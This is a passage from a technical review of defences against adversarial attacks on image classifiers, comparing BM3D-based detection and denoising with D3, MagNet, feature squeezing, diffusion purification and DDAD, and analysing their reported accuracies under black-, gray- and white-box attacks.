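| Area | SSIM after the attack | SSIM after flattening |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, such as sky | 0.51 | 0.94 |
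| Textured, such as grass | 0.97 | 0.06 |

SSIM is therefore higher with strong filtering in the sky and almost none in the grass. BM3D partly achieves this with a single threshold, because a threshold high enough to remove noise from the sky still keeps the large coefficients of the grass. Kherchouche and colleagues chose BM3D partly because its settings can vary from region to region, which would suit perturbations of uneven strength. But their pipeline doesn't vary them, because its predictor gives one threshold per channel for the whole image.

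The search may also choose targets close to the point where restoration fails. Suppose thresholds from 0.25 to 0.5 restore a picture's label, and SSIM falls as the filtering gets stronger. The target is then 0.25, the weakest setting on the list that works. If the network predicts 0.35, the label will probably still be restored, but if it predicts 0.15, the attack may well survive. The training loss penalizes both errors equally, even though predicting too low is worse here. Where moderate filtering raises SSIM, as it can in a noisy digit, the target may lie more safely inside the range that restores the label.

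The steps are rather coarse for colour images. If the thresholds apply to pixel values from 0 to 1, as the paper's notation implies, a step of 0.125 is about 32 grey levels. For a perturbation of 0.03, BM3D's usual rule of 2.7 times the noise level would give a threshold of about 0.08, which lies between the first two values on the list. The window from 32 to 40 grey levels in the earlier example also falls between two values. The list suits MNIST much better, since the same rule gives 0.81 for an MNIST perturbation of 0.3. The network can predict values between the steps, but it learns only from the coarse targets.

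Kherchouche and colleagues call their search exhaustive, but they don't say whether they tried all 729 combinations for each image (nine values for each of three colour channels, or 9 × 9 × 9), searched each channel separately or used the same value for all three. The choice matters because a combination of different values can work when no shared value does, for example if the attack is mostly in one channel. A joint search would have been feasible. At the speed Dabov and colleagues measured on a laptop in 2007, 10,000 CIFAR-10 images would take about ten days with 729 combinations each, and about three hours with nine.

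Two other gaps make the predictor hard to assess. Kherchouche and colleagues don't explain what they did with images that no threshold restored. If they left those out, the network learned only from attacks that BM3D can undo. They also report no test of the pipeline with a fixed threshold, so their results don't show how much the prediction adds to BM3D itself.

### Whether the denoiser suits any classifier

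Kherchouche and colleagues call their method "classifier-agnostic", meaning that it works with any classifier without changes. The denoiser needs only an image as input and leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, but the training targets depend on a classifier in two ways. PGD uses a classifier's gradient to make the attacked images, and a classifier's output then determines which denoised versions count as restored.

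Two classifiers might both recognize horses, one by the outline and the other partly by the texture of the coat. A denoising threshold of 0.5 might restore the correct label for the first but erase the texture that the second uses. A predictor trained with the first classifier would still run in front of the second, but the thresholds it predicts could be too high. The operator of the second classifier might then have to repeat the search and retrain the predictor.

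Kherchouche and colleagues defend only one classifier per dataset. They do not report moving a trained predictor to a different classifier without retraining, although that would test their claim directly.

### Rebuilding patches from clean ones

BM3D looks for similar patches inside the attacked image, which may all contain the same perturbation. *Divide, Denoise, and Defend against Adversarial Attacks* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Shrivastava and Tuzel, 2018) uses patches from other, clean images instead. Its method, D3, cuts the input into overlapping patches and rebuilds each one from a dictionary of clean patches. It finds the dictionary entry that best matches the patch, subtracts it, and repeats this on the remainder until it has used κ entries. It then averages the overlapping patches.

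Choosing κ raises the same difficulty as choosing BM3D's threshold. With few entries, D3 leaves out the attack but also much of the picture, and with more entries it reproduces more of both. As κ increased, accuracy on clean images rose steadily, while accuracy on attacked images rose and then fell. The best κ against DeepFool was 4.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also measured how often D3 produces the same output for a clean patch and its attacked version. When it does, it has completely removed the perturbation from that patch, regardless of the classifier. This happens more often when the dictionary entries differ strongly from each other, because a small change is then less likely to alter which entry fits best, but such entries also make the reconstructed image less accurate. To limit this loss, D3 draws its entries mainly from regions that affect a classifier's output, which improved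 classification accuracy by 4% over random selection.

They tested D3 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using perturbations whose L2 norm was 6% of the image's. Unlike Kherchouche and colleagues, they retrained the classifier on denoised images. The white-box attacks used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces a step that has no usable gradient with a simple substitute. Here the attacker computed the gradient at the denoised image and applied the resulting change to the original.

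| Defence and attacker | Accuracy under DeepFool | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, gray-box | 9.2% | 6.2% |
| D3, gray-box | 64.4% | 67.1% |
| D3, white-box | 13.0% | 34.4% |
| D3 with random choices, white-box | 34.3% | 56.9% |

In the gray-box test, D3 was 69.0% accurate on clean images, so it recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to the attacks. Most of that gain disappeared once the attacker took the defence into account. The random version considers only a fifth of the dictionary for each patch and picks one of the two best matches at random. An attacker can counter this by averaging the gradient over many runs (expectation over transformation, or EOT). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't describe doing so, so a stronger attack might lower the accuracy in the last row of the table.

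Their results also depended on the difficulty of the task. With only 50 ImageNet classes, the random version kept 70.9% accuracy under white-box DeepFool, compared with 91.7% on clean images. A classifier distinguishing fewer classes needs less detail, so the denoiser can filter more strongly. BM3D has a similar advantage on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each.

Another way to help BM3D is to round the pixel values to a few levels first. Suppose these levels are 32 grey values apart and the attacker adds 8 to every pixel. In a flat area whose value lies well inside one step, rounding removes the change completely. In a varied area, about a quarter of the pixels cross into the next step and jump by 32, so the average change is still 8. BM3D still has to remove the perturbation in varied areas, where it is now sparse and strong instead of faint and even.

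### Non-local means in the training data

A denoiser can also help train the classifier. Aneja, Aneja and colleagues (2022), in *Defense against adversarial attacks on deep convolutional neural networks through nonlocal denoising*, applied non-local means to the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images at three strengths and added the results to the training data. They call the denoised copies adversarial examples, although no attack produced them. At test time, the classifier receives the attacked image without denoising.

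Aneja and colleagues attacked the classifiers with FGSM, using perturbations of up to 0.3. At the largest perturbation, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet lost 60.6 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST with ordinary training and 51.3 with the added images. On CIFAR-10, the losses were about 73 and 60 points. Classifiers without pretraining lost about 66 and 56 points on CIFAR-10, a difference of 10 points, although Aneja and colleagues report an improvement of 4%.

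The study compares training on more images with training on fewer, so the gain may come partly from the extra data. A control group with blurred or slightly noisy copies would have shown whether non-local means helped more than other alterations. FGSM is also a weak test because it takes a single step. The study offers little evidence about denoising an image after an attack.

### Non-local means inside the network

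Xie and colleagues moved the denoising into the classifier. They added four blocks to a 152-layer network. Each block applies non-local means to the network's internal responses instead of to pixels, passes the smoothed responses through a small learned layer, and adds the result to the original responses. The network can therefore learn how much weight to give the smoothed responses.

They combined this with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. At each training step, they ran 30 steps of PGD against the current network. The classifier therefore adapted to the denoising, and both adapted to the attack. Training the 152-layer network without the extra blocks took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs.

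In the main tests, the attacker had full access to the network, a budget of 16/256 and a randomly chosen wrong label as the target.

| Network, ImageNet | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Adversarial training with denoising blocks | 55.7% | 42.6% |

Denoising added 3.2 and 3.4 percentage points, so adversarial training accounts for most of the robustness. The gain probably doesn't come from the extra parameters alone, because blocks with the learned layer but no denoising did worse than every denoising version. When Xie and colleagues kept the denoising and removed the learned layer, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD fell from 45.5% to 36.8%. They conclude that denoising "in itself is not sufficient", since suppressing noise may also remove useful signals. BM3D has no equivalent of this layer, and the classifier that receives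 its output has not learned to work with filtered images.

Xie and colleagues also retested a pixel denoiser that Liao and colleagues had trained to make the classifier respond to a denoised image as it does to the clean one. This denoiser had won a defence competition in 2017. Xie and colleagues attacked it with the five best attacks from the same competition, at a budget of 32/256, and counted an image as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly under all five. Accuracy was 0.04%, or 13.4% without the two most damaging attacks. Training the denoiser to recover the correct label did not make it reliable against attacks it had not been trained on.

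### Purification by diffusion models

Since 2022, much of the research on restoring attacked images has used diffusion models. These are neural networks that generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, use one to clean attacked images, a method they call DiffPure. First they add noise to the attacked image x′:

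x(t) = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · n.

Here n is Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the time t increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. After 100 of the usual 1,000 noise steps, α is about 0.90. For pixel values from −1 to 1, the usual scale for these models, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 41 grey levels, which is five times the size of an 8/255 perturbation.

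The noise masks the perturbation, and the diffusion model replaces the lost detail using what it learned from clean images, whereas BM3D can use only the attacked image. The replacement detail need not match the original, as long as the classifier recognizes the object.

Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise increases. They also derive an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean original, which grows with the amount of noise. This limit is smallest when no noise is added and the "purified" image is just the attacked one, so minimizing it alone would mean not purifying at all. In their experiments, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as the noise increased, while accuracy under attack first rose and then fell.

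DiffPure did well in early tests. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra training data. Under BPDA combined with EOT, DiffPure reached 81.40%. Much of the AutoAttack result depended on randomness. When Nie and colleagues removed the noise with a deterministic method, accuracy under attack dropped to 39.86%, although accuracy on clean images rose slightly.

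Randomness can strengthen a defence, but it can also weaken an attack by making the gradient unreliable. Calculating a gradient through many denoising steps also needs a great deal of memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this problem with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation numerically.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that numerical errors were protecting the defence. They gave the attacker a version of the purification with fewer denoising steps, so they could compute its gradient directly. They ran 200 steps of PGD, averaging the gradient over 20 random runs at each step. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.38% with the adjoint method to 46.84%.

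They compared direct gradients with BPDA for DiffPure and three other defences. GDMP is also a diffusion method, ADP uses a related generative model, and DISCO is a denoiser that predicts each pixel's clean colour from its surroundings.

| Defence, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
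| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

An adversarially trained network of the same design was 66.0% accurate under PGD. Lee and Kim's own version of purification, which adds little noise in the first rounds and more in later ones, reached 55.8%. Nie and colleagues had reported that purification and adversarial training worked better together, but the stricter attack reversed this finding too. Under attack, one adversarially trained classifier was 69.0% accurate on its own and 58.2% accurate with purification in front of it.

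Lee and Kim's tests of GDMP also show that a denoised image can stay close to its input without recovering the correct label. GDMP guides each denoising step to keep the image similar to the input. Without this guidance, accuracy was 87.7% on clean images and 38.4% under attack. With SSIM as the guide, accuracy rose to 93.8% on clean images but fell to 6.9% under attack. The input is the attacked image, so staying close to it preserves the perturbation along with the image content. Measured with BPDA, the drop was much smaller, from 75.2% without guidance to 74.0% with SSIM. Kherchouche and colleagues use SSIM more safely, because they compare with the clean original and only after the correct label has been recovered.

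Later work supports the lower figures. *ADBM* (2024) describes the earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure as insufficient and runs PGD with the full gradient, which requires far more computation. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was between 41% and 46%, depending on how it removed the noise. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites evidence that earlier tests overestimated the benefits of diffusion models, especially for purification. It also discusses the concern that the models' internal randomness causes gradient masking, in which an attack fails because it lacks a useful gradient rather than because the image is hard to attack.

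Unlike BM3D, diffusion models still achieve 41% to 46% accuracy against an attacker who can work through the whole purification process. However, they are much slower. Nie and colleagues consider DiffPure too slow for real-time use, and its running time grows with the amount of noise it adds.

Neither Nie and colleagues nor Lee and Kim include BM3D in their main comparisons. The published accuracies of the Kherchouche pipeline and DiffPure come from different classifiers and attacks, so they don't show which method restores more labels. A direct test would use the same classifier for both and give the attacker an equally good gradient through each. BM3D's patch search and hard threshold have no useful gradient, so the test would need a workable substitute for them.

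## Joining the detector to the denoiser

In the Kherchouche pipeline, every image goes to the detector first. If the SVM detects no attack, the image passes unchanged to the classifier, which has no protection of its own. If the SVM flags the image, the pipeline filters it with BM3D at the predicted strength instead of rejecting it, and the classifier labels the result.

The detector is meant to keep clean images out of the denoiser. Kherchouche and colleagues point out that denoising can blur a clean image, which leads the classifier to make more mistakes. A false alarm still sends a clean image through the denoiser, and a missed attack reaches the classifier with its perturbation intact.

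### Accuracy on clean images

Let A be the classifier's accuracy on clean images and F the detector's false positive rate. Only a share F of the clean images reaches the denoiser. In the worst case, the classifier would have labelled all of these correctly and mislabels all of them after filtering. So

accuracy on clean images ≥ A − F.

On CIFAR-10 this gives 98.5% − 2.0% = 96.5%. The same sum gives 97.5% on MNIST and 66.9% on Tiny-ImageNet.

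The real loss is probably much smaller, since classifiers can still recognize most images after slight blurring. If filtering caused one in ten of the flagged clean images to be misclassified, accuracy on CIFAR-10 would fall by only 0.2 points, to 98.3%. The actual figure is unknown because the paper's tables don't include the whole pipeline's accuracy on clean images.

A high false positive rate lowers the guaranteed accuracy considerably. With the 21.8% that the later retest found on Tiny-ImageNet, the worst case for a 69.2% classifier would be 47.4%. If filtering caused errors on only one in ten flagged images, accuracy would still be about 67%, so false alarms do little harm as long as the filter does little damage to clean images. That condition may not hold, because the network that predicts the denoising threshold learned only from attacked images and could set it too high for clean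 ones. On the other hand, Aldahdooh and colleagues suspect that noisy photographs cause most of the false alarms on Tiny-ImageNet, and BM3D could even improve those photographs.

### Accuracy under attack

For attacked images, let D be the share that the detector flags, R the share of flagged images that the classifier labels correctly after denoising, and U the share of unflagged images that it labels correctly anyway. Then

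accuracy under attack = D × R + (1 − D) × U.

In the earlier example, 800 of 1,000 attacked images fool the classifier, and the detector flags 760 of the 800. If denoising restores 95% of those 760, it recovers 722. Of the 200 failed attacks, the detector flags 150, and 145 of these keep their correct label after filtering. The other 50 go straight to the classifier, which labels them correctly. In total, 722 + 145 + 50 = 917 images are labeled correctly, an accuracy of 91.7%.

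Among the images that did fool the classifier, U is zero by definition, so accuracy is D × R and cannot exceed the detection rate, however good the denoiser is. The retest found a detection rate of 52.16% for BIM at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. If the denoiser restored 95% of the flagged images, then of 1,000 successful attacks the detector would flag about 522 and the denoiser would restore about 496, giving an accuracy of 49.6%. For PGD with an L2 budget of 0.25, the detection rate was 7.4%, so even a perfect denoiser would leave more than nine in ten successful attacks uncorrected.

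The 49.6% is only illustrative because it combines figures from different experiments. The detection rate was measured with the 2020 version of the detector and a simpler classifier. The 95% stands in for a restoration rate, which Kherchouche and colleagues do not report separately. It is the accuracy of the whole 2021 pipeline under seven steps of gray-box PGD, and it is a fair substitute only because they also report that the detector caught every successful PGD attack on CIFAR-10.

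Multiplying the two rates also assumes that R is the same for the images the detector flags and the ones it misses. It may not be, because the detector tends to miss faint perturbations, which are often the easiest to filter out. BM3D might therefore have undone many of the attacks that the detector misses.

### MagNet: rejecting some images and rebuilding the rest

*MagNet* (2017), by Meng and Chen, also has a detector and a restoring stage, but routes images in almost the opposite way. One or more detector networks learn what normal images look like, and MagNet discards any image that lies too far from the normal ones. All other images go through a "reformer", an autoencoder that compresses and rebuilds each image, which should move a slightly altered image back towards the normal ones. The detectors and the reformer need no adversarial images for training.

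The two stages therefore cover different attacks. The detector should catch large perturbations, and the reformer handles small ones. If rejecting an attacked image counts as a success, the share of attacks that fail is D + (1 − D) × R, where R is now the restoration rate among the images that the detector missed. With the same illustrative rates of 52.16% and 95%, this share is 97.6%, compared with 49.6% for the Kherchouche routing. However, accuracy on clean images is lower, because those that set off the detector are rejected and the rest go through the autoencoder. If 2% of clean images set off the detector and the classifier is 90% accurate on rebuilt images, only 88.2% of clean images get a correct label.

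Counting rejections as successes can also make a detector look better than it is. *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) scores its detector by adding the flagged images to the unflagged images that the classifier labels correctly. Against a weak FGSM attack on MNIST, this total was 99.96%. But the classifier alone labelled 96.3% of the same images correctly, and the detector flagged some of those, amounting to about 19% of all the images. A system that rejects flagged images would have given no label for that 19%, while one that denoises them would probably have kept most of the correct labels.

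The same paper tested MagNet's detector without the reformer. The FGSM and PGD rates are averages over several budgets.

| Attack | MagNet detection, MNIST | MagNet detection, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false positive rate) | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| FGSM | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD | 100.0% | 0.6% |
| CW | 40.6% | 13.2% |
| DeepFool | 97.0% | 57.3% |
| Square | 99.9% | 94.0% |
| HopSkipJump | 98.3% | 0.6% |
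| Spatial | 1.6% | 2.3% |

On CIFAR-10, MagNet's detector flags PGD images no more often than clean ones, so the defense against that attack depends entirely on the reformer. The detector catches 94% of Square images, which the scene-statistics detector almost entirely missed on the same dataset. Later attacks broke MagNet, and Kherchouche and colleagues note that one of them used CW images transferred from another network.

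### Comparing predictions before and after filtering

A filter can also serve as the detector, as in feature squeezing. For each simplified copy of an image, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, add up the absolute differences between the copy's class probabilities and the original's, and they reject the image if any sum passes a threshold. Across eleven attacks that took no account of the defence, they report detection rates of 98% on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5% false positives. They leave the method's resistance to adaptive attacks for future work.

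The adaptive noise reduction of Liang and colleagues flags an image when filtering changes its label. This is a simpler signal than the one in feature squeezing, which adds up the changes in the class probabilities and compares the total with a threshold. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the classifier gives an image a 90% probability of "deer" and 10% of "horse", and filtering changes these to 55% and 45%. The differences add up to 0.70, so feature squeezing with a threshold of 0.5 flags the image, but adaptive noise reduction does not because the label is still "deer". If the probabilities instead go from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the differences add up to only 0.04, but the label changes, so only adaptive noise reduction flags the image.

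If the detector uses the label test, giving each flagged image its filtered label produces the same labels as filtering every image. Flagged images get their filtered labels, and unflagged images have the same label with or without the filter. The system therefore makes the same mistakes on clean images as one that filters everything. To leave clean images unfiltered, the detector has to use other information, such as the pixel statistics in the Kherchouche pipeline.

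These methods also tend to fail at detection and restoration together, because filtering hardly changes the prediction when the perturbation survives it. When the L2 budget of PGD rose from 0.25 to 0.5 in the retest on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing's detection rate fell from 73.6% to 45.4%, while the scene-statistics detector's rate rose to 13.7%.

### Filtering every image

The simplest design omits the detector and sends every image through the denoiser, so no attack can reach the classifier unfiltered. DiffPure and most other purification methods work this way.

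Whether a detector improves on filtering every image depends on how many attacks it catches and how common attacks are. Suppose filtering lowers accuracy on clean images by 9 points and restores 95% of successful attacks. A detector with a 2% false positive rate avoids nearly all of that loss. If it also catches every attack, it is better at any attack rate. If it catches 52.16%, accuracy on attacked images is about 45 points lower than with filtering everything, and filtering everything gives higher overall accuracy once more than about one image in six is an attack.

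Most systems see far fewer attacks than that, so using the detector nearly always gives higher average accuracy. But average accuracy is a poor guide if one misread stop sign matters more than a hundred blurred images of animals, and an operator might then accept the blur.

### One statistic for both stages

Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) use the Kherchouche routing with newer components in *DDAD* (Distributional-Discrepancy-based Adversarial Defense). They describe MagNet as the only earlier defence with a similar structure, but the Kherchouche pipeline is closer because it also denoises only flagged images. DDAD's main novelty is the use of one statistic both to detect attacks and to train the denoiser.

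The statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much two batches of images differ. Its square is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(x, z)],

where E is an average, k is a measure of similarity between two images, x and x′ come from one batch, and z and z′ come from the other. If images are as similar across the batches as within them, say 0.8 on average, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.6 = 0. If the similarity across batches is only 0.5, the result is 0.6. Zhang and colleagues base k partly on the responses in the classifier's second-to-last layer, and tune it to separate clean batches from attacked ones.

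DDAD compares each incoming batch of 100 images with a reserve of clean ones. If the difference is below a threshold, the whole batch goes straight to the classifier. Otherwise, the whole batch goes through the denoiser first. The denoiser is a neural network. Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to attacked images and train the network to turn them into images that have a low MMD from clean ones and that the classifier labels correctly.

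They motivate the design with a theorem for two-class problems:

error on attacked images ≤ error on clean images + d₁.

Here d₁ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the clean and attacked distributions assign to the same set of images. If the classifier misclassifies 5% of clean images and d₁ is 0.2, it misclassifies at most 25% of attacked ones. An attacker who evades the detector by making the attacked images statistically normal would therefore lose most of the errors the attack was meant to cause.

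The argument is weaker for the detector as built, which measures MMD because d₁ is very hard to estimate from a finite sample. The theorem does not cover MMD, and two batches can have a small MMD under one choice of kernel k and still have a large d₁. The bound also gives no information once d₁ reaches 1, and d₁ can be as high as 2.

Zhang and colleagues trained both stages on one attack and tested them on others. The results below use an L∞ budget of 8/255. They attacked DDAD with the same version of PGD that Lee and Kim used on DiffPure, and tested the adversarially trained network with AutoAttack.

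| Defence, CIFAR-10 | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained network of the same design | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 46.8% |
| Lee and Kim's purification | 90.2% | 55.8% |
| DDAD's denoiser on every image | 85.1% | 71.8% |
| DDAD with its detector | 94.2% | 67.5% |

In the last two rows, adding the detector raises accuracy by 9.1 points on clean images and lowers it by 4.2 points under attack. If every batch is either all clean or all attacked, the detector raises overall accuracy as long as fewer than about two-thirds of the batches are attacked. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, DDAD reached 78.6% on clean images and 53.9% under attack, while Lee and Kim's method reached 70.7% and 42.2%.

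DDAD is also fast enough for practical use. It processed the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 32 seconds on one data-centre GPU, but a service that receives images one at a time would have to queue them until it had a batch.

The figures under attack deserve caution, even though the attack had access to both stages. As printed, the attack algorithm changes the images in the direction that raises the sum of the MMD and 0.01 times the classification loss. Raising the MMD makes a batch easier to detect, so an attacker who wanted to reach the classifier without denoising would lower it.

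An attacker might not have to lower the MMD by much. On ImageNet, DDAD's accuracy under attack was 53.75% with any detection threshold from 0.010 to 0.025, and 0.46% from 0.030 upwards. Attacked batches therefore seem to score between 0.025 and 0.030, while Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.020. An attack that cut the MMD by a third would get past the detector, and without the denoiser the classifier's accuracy under attack is only 0.46%.

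Checking images in batches also gives attackers a way to evade the detector. When Zhang and colleagues mixed 10 attacked CIFAR-10 images with 90 clean ones, accuracy on the mixture was 91.2%. They explain that the detector tends to pass such batches as clean. In that case, the clean images account for about 84.7 of the 91.2 points, and the classifier must have labelled about 65% of the attacked images correctly without the denoiser. An unprotected classifier normally gets almost none right when the attack targets it directly, so these images were probably aimed at the denoiser instead. An attacker who slipped a single image into a batch of 99 clean ones could ignore the denoiser and attack only the classifier. The Kherchouche detector checks each image separately, so an attacker can't hide one among clean images, but on CIFAR-10 it has only 1,024 coefficients per image to work with.

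## Reported results under the three threat models

To test the whole pipeline, Kherchouche and colleagues attacked images, passed them through the detector and denoiser, and counted how many the classifier then labelled correctly. They report higher accuracy than earlier defences in most tests, but the pipeline does much worse when the attack takes the denoiser into account. They took most of the comparison figures from another paper that used different classifiers, so the size of the improvement is hard to interpret.

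### The experiment

Kherchouche and colleagues built their own MNIST classifier, which has a clean accuracy of 99.4%. Their CIFAR-10 classifier (98.5%) comes from the work on AutoAugment, a method that learns how best to vary training images, and their Tiny-ImageNet classifier (69.2%) is a published 50-layer network. They mention no adversarial training for any of the three.

PGD used the usual budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for the two colour datasets. It ran for 40 or 100 steps on MNIST and for 7, 20, 40 or 100 steps on the others, with up to 1,000 steps in the white-box tests. The CW attacks used Carlini and Wagner's own code with κ set to 20 and 50, but the paper doesn't give the norm. The FGSM and PGD code came from CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks.

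The attack settings come from *ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), where each PGD step on the colour datasets changes a pixel value by 2/255. A value can therefore reach the edge of an 8/255 budget in four steps. Seven steps are enough to use the whole budget, and further steps only improve the choice of direction.

Kherchouche and colleagues don't describe the substitute networks used in their black-box tests or report how often the transferred images fooled the classifier without the defence. Yang and colleagues report that PGD attacks made on a copy trained in the same way as their classifier cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.4% to 7.6% with 7 steps, and to zero with 40. A substitute that resembled the target less would probably have produced weaker attacks. If Kherchouche and colleagues' transferred images had fooled the classifier only one time in ten, it would have been about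 90% accurate without the defence.

The number of test images is also missing. On Tiny-ImageNet, the pipeline's accuracy under black-box PGD is just below the clean accuracy of 69.2%, which suggests that the test images include some the classifier got wrong before any attack.

### The baselines

**Adversarial training** changes the classifier instead of filtering its input. Mądry and colleagues choose the weights θ by solving

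min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the training images and δ must stay within the budget. For each batch of images, PGD looks for the perturbation that most raises the current network's loss. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those attacked images. The network pays for this in clean accuracy. When Yang and colleagues trained the same 18-layer network both ways on CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 93.4% with ordinary training and 79.4% with adversarial training.

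**Thermometer encoding** replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, with more ones for higher values. With ten levels, a value of 0.37 might become three ones followed by seven zeros. A small change to the pixel then either leaves the row unchanged or flips a digit. This is meant to stop thousands of tiny changes from adding up smoothly, as they do in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model.

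**ME-Net** deletes part of the image and reconstructs it:

1. Keep each pixel with probability p and set the others to zero.
2. Treat the image as a matrix. For CIFAR-10, the three colour channels side by side make one of 32 × 96.
3. Find a simple matrix M that agrees with the pixels that remain, and classify it in place of the original image.

"Simple" here means low rank, so that a few patterns, combined in different amounts, produce every row. One of the methods that Yang and colleagues tested minimizes

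½ Σ (Mᵢⱼ − Xᵢⱼ)² + λ‖M‖\*,

where X is the masked image, the sum covers only the pixels that remain, and ‖M‖\* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly each pattern contributes. For most CIFAR-10 images, fewer than five patterns capture 90% of the image's energy. Random deletion breaks up the perturbation, and the reconstruction favours structure that extends across the picture. BM3D also relies on repetition, but between small patches.

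ME-Net processes every image, clean or attacked, and its classifier trains on ten reconstructions of each training image. Like BM3D's threshold, the choice of p, the fraction of pixels kept, involves a compromise between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. Without adversarial training, keeping 80% to 100% of the pixels gave 94.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 23.5% under 100 steps of white-box PGD. Keeping 40% to 60% lowered clean accuracy to 89.2% but raised accuracy under attack to 41.6%. The ME-Net figures in the white-box comparison below come from a version that also uses adversarial training.

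### The accuracy figures

| Attack | Attacker | Kherchouche pipeline | ME-Net | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 20 steps | Black-box | 98.2% | 91.8% | Not given |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 20 steps | Gray-box | 94.8% | 84.0% | Not given |
| CIFAR-10, CW, κ = 50 | Gray-box | 75.8% | 77.1% | Not given |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 7 steps | White-box | 71.2% | 74.1% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 1,000 steps | White-box | 69.6% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
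| Tiny-ImageNet, PGD, 7 steps | White-box | 36.0% | 38.8% | 23.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PGD, 1,000 steps | White-box | 34.8% | 28.5% | 22.1% |
| MNIST, PGD, 1,000 steps | White-box | 94.7% | 91.0% | 91.6% |

Thermometer encoding appears only in the black-box comparison, where it scores 77.7% on CIFAR-10 under 7 steps of PGD and 41.1% on MNIST under 40 steps. Kherchouche and colleagues omit it from their white-box table, although Yang and colleagues had measured it at 12.3% on CIFAR-10 under 1,000 steps, even with adversarial training.

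The baseline figures seem to be copied from the ME-Net paper rather than rerun, since all but one match its numbers to the decimal. The exception is ME-Net's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet under 20 steps of black-box PGD, which Yang and colleagues give as 66.0% and Kherchouche and colleagues as 60.0%. The lower figure is probably a mistake, since the accuracies for 7 and 40 steps are 66.3% and 65.8%. Another ME-Net figure, 96.2% for gray-box FGSM on MNIST, is wrongly placed in the column for 20 steps of PGD. Neither error changes which defence ranks first.

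It matters more that the defences protect different classifiers. In the white-box CIFAR-10 comparison, the classifier behind the pipeline is 98.5% accurate on clean images, while the adversarially trained network reaches 87.3% and ME-Net 88.7%. Dividing the accuracy under 1,000 steps by the clean accuracy gives the share that each defence preserves:

- On CIFAR-10, the pipeline preserves 71%, ME-Net 62% and adversarial training 54%.
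- On Tiny-ImageNet, the shares are 50%, 51% and 48%.
- On MNIST, they are 95%, 93% and 93%.

By this measure, the pipeline's lead over ME-Net shrinks from 14.5 points to about 9 on CIFAR-10 and disappears on Tiny-ImageNet. The measure is somewhat unfair to the pipeline, because adversarial training itself lowers clean accuracy and a defence that avoids this loss deserves credit for it. But the pipeline also started with a stronger CIFAR-10 classifier than the ones in the ME-Net paper, an advantage unrelated to detection or denoising. Running all the defences on one classifier would have separated the two effects.

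### What the attacker gains from knowing more

With 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, the pipeline's accuracy falls below clean accuracy by 0.3 points against a black-box attacker, 3.7 points against a gray-box attacker and 27.9 points against a white-box attacker. On Tiny-ImageNet, the losses are 0.1, 0.3 and 33.4 points. Knowing the classifier helps the attacker only a little when the defence is unknown, and nearly all of the white-box loss comes from taking the denoiser into account.

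A black-box attacker uses the gradient of a substitute model, which differs from the target's. In the earlier linear example, an attack with the exact gradient raised the total by about 9.2. If the substitute's weights match the sign of the target's for only 60% of the pixel values, the other 40% of the changes lower the total, and the net rise is about 1.8. This leaves the denoiser a much weaker perturbation to counter.

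A gray-box attacker gets the full 9.2, but only in the image before filtering. Much of the perturbation may consist of patterns that BM3D removes, and the attacker cannot tell which ones. Increasing gray-box PGD from 7 to 100 steps lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 95.0% to 94.5%, because the additional steps raised the loss on the unfiltered image, which the classifier never receives.

A white-box attacker can find out which changes the filter does not remove and limit the perturbation to those, for example by using a pattern that repeats across similar patches. The perturbation can then do more harm without being larger.

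In the gray-box test on CIFAR-10, the pipeline was 88.4% accurate under FGSM and 95.0% accurate under 7-step PGD, even though FGSM, a single-step attack, is normally weaker than PGD. ME-Net's accuracy was about the same under both, at 85.1% and 84.9%. The pipeline's threshold predictor learned only from PGD images, so it may choose poor thresholds for other attacks. FGSM also changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget, while PGD can change many by less, so FGSM's perturbation is often larger overall.

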